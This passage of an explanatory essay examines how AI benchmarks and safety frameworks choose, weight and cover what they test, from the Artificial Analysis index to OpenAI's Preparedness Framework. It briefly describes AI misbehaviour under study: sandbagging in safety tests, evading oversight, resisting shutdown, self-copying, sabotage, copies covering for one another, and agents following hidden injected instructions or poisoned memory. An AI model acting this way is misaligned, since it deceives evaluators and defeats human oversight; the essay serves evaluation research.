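This is positive when *n* is greater than 1.5, so adding the second mathematics test reverses the order, even though it provides no new information about either model. A leads whenever mathematics makes up more than 60% of the average. An evaluator with two honesty tests would therefore need four mathematics tests to put A ahead.

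If an evaluator averages the tests within each subject and then averages the two subjects, mathematics makes up half the score however many tests it has. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a subject. If algebra and geometry are separate subjects, mathematics makes up two thirds of the score again. AILuminate has 12 equally weighted hazard categories. Splitting one of them into two, with all 13 weighted equally, would raise its share of the score from 8.3% to 15.4%.

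### Broader benchmarks have less stable rankings

Dehghani and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *The Benchmark Lottery*, where they argued that the choice of tasks alone can change which machine-learning method appears best. The models they compared are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the models are.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a benchmark diverse when its tasks rank the models differently. They measured how much a benchmark's overall ranking moves after a change that ought to be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to such changes.

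When every task ranks the models in the same order, an evaluator can drop or duplicate any task without changing the overall ranking. That ranking is stable, but most of the tasks are redundant for producing it. Adding forgotten criteria to a narrow evaluation usually makes the rankings differ more between tasks, so the evaluator has to choose the weights more carefully.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2026

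Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes one of the best-known combined scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records how often the tests and weights changed during 2026.

| Version | Main additions and upgrades | Removed | Leading models |
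|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | AA-Omniscience (knowledge and hallucination), GDPval-AA (workplace tasks), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPT-5.2, then Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| 4.1, June | Newer versions of GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench (computer tasks using typed commands) | IFBench (following instructions) | Claude Opus 5, by August |
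| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (questions about documents) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 𝜏³-Banking (customer service) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond (difficult questions), a new version of CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5.5, then Gemini 4 Carbon |

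By version 5.0, Artificial Analysis had removed or updated every test from January's index. It had good reasons for many of the changes. When it announced version 4.2, it explained that the best models had saturated GPQA Diamond, so the test could no longer separate them. It also wanted more realistic tasks, and more private test sets so that developers couldn't tune their models to the questions.

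However, scores from different versions are not comparable. The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* that the best models scored about 50 on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August and scored 51 on version 4.3 a month later.

Most of the changes at the top of the table happened because companies released new models, so the effect of the tests is easier to see by comparing the same two models across versions of the index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* reproduces an early analysis, apparently based on the index before version 4.2, in which Artificial Analysis said Astra performed similarly to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was 4 points ahead on version 4.2 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership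 with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 6 points ahead on version 4.3.

Two of the tests account for about two thirds of that 6-point lead. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. Hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, so the 41-point difference adds about 2 points to the index. Astra also scored 19.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10% and so adds about 2 more. But Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, so a company that wanted a model for the kind of work in that test could reasonably have preferred Sol, the older model.

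Version 4.3 also turned Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Astra into a tie, although the two tests that Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded made up only 15% of the index. An update in August kept the same tests and mainly changed the graders, and Artificial Analysis reported that the rankings stayed largely the same. These updates fit the view that rankings among close rivals depend heavily on the choice of tests, but they were not controlled experiments, since Artificial Analysis made several small changes at once.

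Version 5.0 changed the index more, giving about half the weight to tests that were not in version 4.3. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell further behind. The best one was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 behind on version 5.0, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had promised to release the weights but hadn't yet done so. The best model with published weights was 26 points behind.

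IT之家 attributes the wider gap to private questions, which remove the advantage that some models had gained by training for public tests. That may be partly right, since private test sets or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. But the new tests also cover different work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, a difference that accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Separating the two explanations would require comparing public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

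The categories can also hide how much weight a skill has, because tests of the same skill can fall under different categories. Version 5.0 has four categories worth 25% each, including coding and science. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10 points of the coding share and Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15 points of the science share, so a quarter of the whole index consists of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal.

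### When the weights matter less

Defenders of equal weights point out that they are simple and hard to manipulate. An evaluator who can choose any weights can wait for the results, then pick the ones that favour a preferred model. Equal weights prevent this if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing any scores, and if the tests are similar in importance and don't overlap much. They offer little protection when the evaluator can still add tests or divide categories. In the two-model example, an evaluator who wants A to win can add a second mathematics test and truthfully report that every test has the same weight. It is safer to agree on the weights of a few broad subjects before choosing the tests within each.

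Another reply is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so changing the weights makes little difference. This is true when one model beats another on every test, because no set of positive weights can reverse their order. It is also a reasonable defence of an index used to separate strong models from weak ones.

A high correlation between subjects is much less reassuring when the choice is between the best few models. Suppose three weaker models join A and B, with scores in mathematics and honesty of 60 and 50, 40 and 35, and 20 and 15. The correlation between the two subjects across all five models is 0.93. The three weaker models stay in the same order whatever the weights, but A and B still change places when the weight on mathematics passes 60%. The leading models in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index also have different strengths. IT之家 reports that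 Claude Opus 5.5 came first on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A buyer choosing among them needs to know which of those tests resemble the work the model will do.

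## Why convenient and familiar abilities are tested most

After evaluators choose and weight their criteria, they still need tests, and some criteria are much easier to test than others. An old exam comes with an answer key, and anyone can download last year's benchmark. But to test whether a model would hide its mistakes from a supervisor, evaluators have to build a simulated workplace where it could make a mistake and have a reason to hide it. They may therefore end up with many tests of abilities that are easy to measure, already have tests, or are familiar from testing people. Published benchmarks show what evaluators chose to test but rarely include their reasons.

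### Convenience

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out articles that weren't about models' abilities, reported no results or required audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these and kept 445, dropping those that only repackaged older benchmarks.

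An expert then answered the same set of questions about each benchmark, such as what it was meant to measure, where its tasks came from and how it scored answers. As a check, the team reviewed 46 randomly chosen articles twice. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, so the review's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is sometimes unavoidable, as with harmlessness, which has no agreed definition. But it gives developers more freedom to choose the definition that is easiest to test.

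Convenience sampling means taking tasks from whatever data are readily available. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part, or about 39% in total. Elsewhere in the article they give 27.0% as the overall figure, so the true total may be lower. They found that 55.2% of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which researchers define the range of possible tasks and deliberately choose from across it. Only 17.1% chose any tasks at random from a defined range.

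Many evaluators reuse questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A test made up of AIME questions would therefore not reveal that language models have more trouble with large numbers.

Convenience probably affects scoring too. Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored at least some answers by exact matching, where a program checks whether the model's answer is identical to the correct one, and 40.7% used only this method. Exact matching is fast, cheap and easy for others to repeat, but it only works when a correct answer can take just one form. It can't be used to score how well a chatbot comforts a bereaved customer, for example. A team that chooses exact matching before discussing which abilities matter therefore rules out testing many of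 them.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary English. In 28.5%, researchers had made up all the tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Convenience is not the only reason for the shortage of real tasks. Invented tasks also let researchers change one detail at a time and see whether the answer changes.

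The review is better evidence of how researchers choose questions within a subject than of how they choose the subject. Reasoning was the topic of 18.5% of the benchmarks and alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) of 8.1%, but that could be because more researchers are interested in reasoning. Showing that convenience decided the topic would require knowing which topics the researchers considered and rejected. Because the review covers conference papers, it also doesn't show what companies test in private.

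Tests that are quick to mark can be run more often. If an expert needs half an hour to mark each simulated consultation with a pharmacy chatbot, 100 consultations take 50 hours for every version of the chatbot. A multiple-choice test can run on all the versions overnight. A team that updates its chatbot every week could sensibly run the multiple-choice test weekly and the consultations before major releases. It would be a mistake to drop the consultations and describe the multiple-choice results as evidence of how the chatbot treats customers.

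### Inherited questions

The easiest questions to obtain are often those in an existing benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones, and 7.7% took all their tasks from another benchmark. A team that reuses questions also reuses the earlier team's decisions about what to leave out. If one team writes a safety test with no questions about children, a second rewords it and a third translates it, none of the three tests will cover children. A developer whose model passes all three may mistake the results for three independent pieces of evidence.

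Reusing benchmarks can also make research more informative. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) describes SafeAgents, a study of systems in which several AI agents work together. Its researchers ran existing safety benchmarks on different arrangements of agents. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group with a central coordinator. If the researchers had written new questions for the group, they could not have told whether the arrangement or the questions caused the increase.

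Bean and colleagues still prefer new data. They warn that old questions are more likely to be in a model's training data, and that a team using someone else's questions has less control over what it measures. They want teams that reuse data to explain what they changed and report results on both the old benchmark and the new one. Readers could then trace where an omission came from, though the missing topic would still be untested.

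Safety researchers who work on agents complain that they have too many unrelated tests. Li and colleagues recommend a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks so that people can compare models and follow progress over time. But everyone who relied on the set would miss whatever it leaves out. The tests would need to be replaced regularly, and some of the replacements should come from people who had no part in choosing the originals.

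These reuse figures count each benchmark once, however many people use it. But a benchmark that appears in every major model announcement matters far more than one nobody has run since publication. The review therefore shows that reuse is common among new benchmarks, but not how much the field as a whole depends on a few old ones.

### Tests made for people

Human exams are another ready source of questions. Their results seem easy to interpret, because people know roughly what a good mark means for a human candidate. But exams can leave out abilities that examiners can assume human candidates have. A student who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years with patients and has learned to notice fear, ask for help and admit doubt, so the written exam needn't test these things. A language model can pass the same exam without any of that experience, so an evaluator who reuses it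 leaves those abilities untested.

Examiners can usually assume that people will answer consistently. As Bean and colleagues note, an exam for people is unlikely to repeat a question in different words, but small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer. A test of a model should therefore include such repeats.

Anthropocentric bias is the treatment of human abilities and methods as the standard for other minds. It can lead an evaluator to misread a failure. Suppose a model knows the right dose of a drug but loses the mark because it left out a bracket in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. Human experts rarely fail this way, so the evaluator may conclude that the model doesn't know the dose. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required such structured formats for at least some answers. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing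 retries.

The same bias can lead an evaluator to dismiss a success. A model might multiply numbers by a method no schoolchild would recognise, yet give correct answers for new numbers of any length. It would be odd to insist that it can't multiply because it doesn't do it as people do. An evaluator may reasonably worry that a model with an unusual method has only memorised a table of answers. How human the method looks is a poor guide to whether this has happened, but testing the model on new problems would reveal it, because the table wouldn't cover them all.

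The most serious effect on the scope of evaluation may be that evaluators overlook abilities people don't have. Exams for people don't test what a candidate would do with a thousand copies of themselves, or whether those copies would cover for one another, so an evaluator who starts from human exams is unlikely to think of testing this. About a third of the benchmarks (32.4%) compared models with human results, which helps readers interpret the scores but also favours tasks that people can finish in a reasonable time.

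Familiarity also depends on where the evaluator lives. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has separate sections on US history and US foreign policy, but none on the history or foreign policy of India or Nigeria. Translating the US sections into Hindi would test whether a model can answer questions about the United States in Hindi. That might suit an American company with Hindi-speaking customers, but a high score would be weak evidence that the model knows what people in India need it to know.

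Safety tests have a similar slant. Li and colleagues found that benchmarks for AI agents mostly define harm from a Western, English-speaking point of view, and that none systematically examines how judgements of safety differ between cultures, languages or legal systems. Such judgements could differ, for example, on whether an assistant may tell a man's family about his diagnosis before it tells him.

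### How a coverage audit works

An evaluator can look for gaps with a coverage audit, which compares a set of tests with a list of what they should cover. In 2025, researchers did this using a list from a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. The list contained 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks and checked which items each question tested.

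| Benchmark | Main content | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 115,700 | 59.3% |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 58,492 | 30.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 5.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 3.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | 2,500 | 1.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 0.4% |

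The collection had too many questions to label by hand, so experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. It then labelled the whole collection, and could give a question more than one label.

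The results depend on the averaging method. The third column of this table gives each count as a share of all 194,955 questions. The last column gives the average of the percentages from the six benchmarks, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one.

| What the questions test | Questions | Share of all questions | Average across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
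| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use abilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
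| AI research and development | 0 | 0% | 0% |

None of the questions tested whether AI systems would collude or conflict with one another. A developer could therefore publish scores on all six benchmarks, based on nearly 200,000 questions, without providing any information about some of the dangers that most concern regulators.

### Testing the audit

BBQ supplies 30% of the questions and about 96% of those on bias. Bias ranks second when all the questions are pooled. When each benchmark counts equally, it ranks third with 17%, and BBQ accounts for about 15 of those 17 percentage points. Without BBQ, only about 1% of the questions would be about bias. The audit therefore supports the claim that these benchmarks contain many questions about bias, but not the claim that benchmark developers in general give bias much attention.

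The pool's figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU matches the benchmark's total only if it includes the development, validation and training questions, which evaluators don't normally use to score a model. The test set has 14,042 questions. With the test set alone, BBQ would have made up about 63% of the pool, though averaging across benchmarks limits the distortion.

Some of the labels were applied too loosely. The labelling model counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement, so most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU. But a wrong date in a history exam may only reflect missing knowledge, which is different from inventing a court case for a lawyer who asked for precedents. Most of the questions about misalignment with human intentions came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, but a model that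 can describe Kant's views on lying may still lie.

The counts for Humanity's Last Exam look odd too. The labelling model marked 1,852 questions as being about harmful use of abilities, 1,852 about hallucination and 1,855 about unreliability. These near-identical numbers suggest that it gave all three labels to the same questions. If so, the 12.4% average for harmful use comes almost entirely from one doubtful labelling decision repeated across those questions.

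The auditors also grouped the labels into four broad risks, which increased the effect of their generous labelling. They counted 88.2% of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with 0.8% for cyber attacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is high because they treated hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, so a trivia question counts as a test of a model's ability to manipulate people. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, directly concerned manipulation, persuasion or deception.

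The zero counts are harder to dismiss, although the experts' check of the labelling model does little to support them. If the 31 cyber questions are typical, a random sample of 597 questions would contain, on average, about 0.1 of them and even fewer on rarer subjects, so the experts had almost no examples for testing whether the labelling model could recognise the rare categories. The format of the tests is a better reason to believe the zeros, because a model answering a multiple-choice question has no supervisor to evade and no computer to copy itself to.

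Those zeros come from six benchmarks, which the auditors chose because developers often cite them when they release models. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, where they might have found more on AI research, and the specialised tests for dangerous capabilities that developers and their outside partners run, often in private. The auditors knew about the specialised tests, but argued that the public can't hold companies to account with evidence it can't see. That is a fair point about accountability, but the zeros don't show that nobody tests for these dangers.

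### Safety benchmarks for AI agents

An audit with a different starting point found fewer gaps of this kind. Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks that test whether AI agents, which can use tools and take actions, behave safely. They found 40 dated between April 2023 and March 2026. For each benchmark, they recorded which of ten risks it mainly tested and which it only touched on.

| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
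|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in ways that break the rules | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

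Six benchmarks cover autonomy and control. One, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. Others test whether agents avoid oversight, secretly sabotage work or resist being shut down. So by early 2026 there were tests for two of the abilities with no questions in the EU audit, but not among the popular benchmarks. They were also new, and only one of the six had been peer-reviewed.

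Reliability was one of the best-covered items in the EU audit, but the agent audit found no benchmark devoted to it. The auditors counted different things. The EU team counted questions on which a model might perform poorly or unevenly, which could include almost any hard question. In the agent audit, Li and colleagues looked for benchmarks designed to test whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords an instruction, whether early errors spread through a long plan, and whether an agent acts on facts it has made up. Seven benchmarks touched on these problems, but not as a main aim.

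A full row in the table can still cover a narrow set of tests. The six benchmarks for memory all involve an attacker, such as one who plants false information where an agent will later retrieve it. None tests failures that happen without an attacker. For example, when an agent has more text than it can handle at once, its software may replace the older text with a summary that leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The three benchmarks for environmental risks deal almost entirely with household hazards, such as those a domestic robot might cause.

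Convenience also seems to shape how researchers build agent tests. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified, isolated environments and only one uses live systems. Fixed rules decide the score in 28. In 24, the score measures only unsafe behaviour and not whether the agent can still do useful work, so an agent that refused every task would get an excellent score. Isolation is sometimes prudent, because testing whether an agent will empty a bank account shouldn't put a real customer's money at risk. But a realistic copy of a bank's systems would also be safe, and it would take more work to build.

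The audit's first author initially decided which risks each benchmark covered. Three language models then looked for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but they could see the existing answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the coding look more reliable than it is. Some counts are as small as three or six, so reclassifying a couple of benchmarks would change the findings. A better check would be to have a second person code the benchmarks without seeing the first set of answers.

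Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the choice of test affects which model looks safest. This table has results for three of the models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model is less safe.

| Model | Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | Breaking rules to meet a target (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
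| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A company would reject Grok 4.20 if it tested only for harmful requests, but prefer it if it tested only for hidden instructions. Across all four benchmarks, agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than random orderings would produce. The fourth benchmark could hardly rank the models, since nearly all of them scored zero. The result also can't prove that the risks are unrelated, because so few models were tested. But the reversals in the table are large, and they would matter to anyone who chose a model based only on the safety test that was easiest to run.

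### When the hard tasks run out

A set of tests can cover the right subject and still lack tasks that are difficult enough. Measuring METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, requires tasks of many lengths. In May 2026, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would have taken a skilled person 16 hours or more. Long tasks take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to design several days of work and establish how long a person would need to complete it. Evaluators therefore tend to make short tasks, which are more convenient, even when everyone agrees that long ones matter more.

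When a suite has only five long tasks, each one changes a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. If a model completes three of the five, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 88%, even on the generous assumption that the five are a random, independent sample. If one model could do two days of work and another could do two weeks, the suite might have almost no tasks that could distinguish them. Adding short tasks would not help, because both models would complete nearly all of them.

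## How developers and regulators choose which dangers to test for

The largest AI developers publish policies that name the dangers they will test for before releasing a model. Each listed danger gets its own tests, thresholds and safeguards, while attention to any other danger depends on the company's other teams. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states the criteria for its list and gives reasons for removing one danger, persuasion.

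### OpenAI's entry criteria

OpenAI calls the capabilities it follows most closely "tracked categories". The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development.

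A capability becomes a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
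- **Net new.** Nobody could already cause the harm at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, approves the account of how each danger could lead to harm. Top management can overrule the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI consults outside experts and governments when it thinks this is appropriate, but it decides for itself which dangers to test for.

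If a capability doesn't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a "research category". It then promises to study the danger, work on ways to measure it and share what it learns where feasible. In the July 2026 *GPT-5.6 System Card*, its safety report on a family of models, OpenAI rated the models on the three tracked categories, finding them High in two and below High in self-improvement.

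### Biological weapons and persuasion

The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), included persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. In the table below, the case for biological weapons follows OpenAI's account, while the case for persuasion is a reconstruction.

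| Criterion | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A model guides someone with basic training through making a known pathogen | A model holds millions of private conversations that turn voters against a candidate |
| Measurable | Experts write tests for five stages, from the first idea to release | Experimenters can measure changes of opinion, but not easily what those changes lead to |
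| Severe | A highly dangerous new agent could kill millions | Deaths or huge losses would have to follow indirectly, for example through civil conflict |
| Net new | Novices could not do this with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but tailoring it cheaply to each person may be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Society has few defences once the agent spreads | Opinions can change back, though an election result usually stands |

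Biological weapons meet the criteria for testing fairly easily, although the tests are still indirect. A model that correctly answers questions about laboratory problems might not be able to help a novice complete weeks of practical work. OpenAI can therefore supplement its automated tests with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies.

Persuasion arguably meets every criterion to some degree, but its case is weakest on severity, and OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm in the same sentence that rules persuasion out. Disinformation that decides an election may kill nobody, and economists would struggle to estimate its cost. OpenAI made a value judgement by counting only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, which gives damage to democracy no weight of its own.

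Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain why OpenAI left persuasion out. OpenAI created research categories partly for dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously, and it did not put persuasion there either. It had also been testing persuasion. In 2024 it compared arguments by o1, an early reasoning model, with people's replies on a Reddit debating forum, and rated the model's persuasion risk "medium".

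OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where a picture or video came from. It also forbids customers from using its products for political manipulation, and it investigates influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. That is accurate about the framework, which no longer sets a threshold at which a model's persuasiveness would block its release, but OpenAI was still policing manipulation.

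In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he does not think this excuses the developer. He thinks persuasion should at least have become a research category. A government can require labels on synthetic videos at the same time as a developer checks whether its next model is unusually good at changing minds. Only the developer can run that check before release.

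Later evidence has made the decision harder to defend. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint of June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The donations help meet the "measurable" criterion because they are actions, not just reported opinions. Beating trained professionals also strengthens the case that the capability is new, since no campaign could give every voter a private conversation with a champion debater. But the result is weak evidence of severity, because giving money to a good cause is far less serious than the "Critical" level of 2023, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI did not have this study in April 2025, but it could accept every finding and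 still exclude persuasion under its definition of severe harm. Including persuasion would require either evidence that it could lead to mass casualties or a broader definition.

### The case for and against "measurable"

OpenAI has practical reasons to insist on measurement. Reaching a threshold can be very expensive. If a model reaches Critical for biological weapons, for example, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company needs a way to tell when a model has reached a threshold, and if nobody can test for it, managers under commercial pressure could easily argue that the model hasn't. OpenAI also releases models more often than it used to, so it wants automated tests it can repeat on each one.

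How much the criterion favours familiar dangers depends on how OpenAI reads it. The framework requires only that OpenAI "can construct or adopt" suitable tests, so a danger could qualify before anyone has written them. But in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the new version, OpenAI described tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". On that stricter reading, a new danger could stay off the list because nobody has developed tests for it, and its absence from the list could lead people to put less work into developing them.

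OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had a single category for autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split it, keeping thresholds for self-improvement but moving two other abilities into research categories, which have no thresholds. One was carrying out long tasks without human direction, and the other was a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI explained that self-improvement had its own tests and posed a distinct risk, while the accounts of how the other two could cause harm were not yet mature.

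OpenAI also made nuclear weapons a research category, although the harm they could cause is clearly severe. It gives two reasons. Much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. A would-be bomb maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The second reason concerns how likely the harm is, so it would justify a lower priority even if the tests were easy, whereas the secrecy only explains why OpenAI knows less.

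OpenAI's research categories offset some of the bias, because the dangers in them affect decisions even without thresholds of their own. One category covers sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to work around it or to assume the worst plausible result. Another covers models that undermine their safeguards. If OpenAI discovers this ability in a model that is High or Critical in a tracked category, it requires the safeguards to withstand it.

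Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A developer could address much of this objection by separating two decisions that OpenAI combines. It could start preparing once it has evidence of a serious danger, and require a reliable test only for setting a numerical trigger. Until it has that test, it could rely on expert judgement and wider safety margins.

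InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of what makes a reasoning model more capable.

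### Other developers and the EU code

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two developers had access to much the same research but reached different conclusions about this danger within six months of each other.

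Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. It dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it relies more on risk reports, which are Anthropic's written arguments about how dangerous its models are. A written argument can cover a danger that has no good test, so this approach could make it easier to include persuasion, but it also gives Anthropic more discretion in judging its own models.

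The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes some of the choice away from the developers that sign it. The final version, of July 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories of the code must also look for risks outside its fixed list. They start with broad categories, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list the specific risks that could arise from their own model. They then analyse these and decide which are systemic. The code suggests some risks that rarely appear in developers' policies, such as discrimination, damage to mental health and concentration of power. The fixed list makes it harder for developers to leave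 out an inconvenient risk, and the search can add unfamiliar ones. But developers carry out the search themselves, so they may miss new risks they don't want to find.

The EU code led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document covers the same four risks as the code, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now uses two lists of risks and two definitions of severe harm.

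Manipulation returned to a list of dangers but did not get the same treatment as the others. OpenAI has three tiers of risk each for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation. It says it is at an early stage in this area and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

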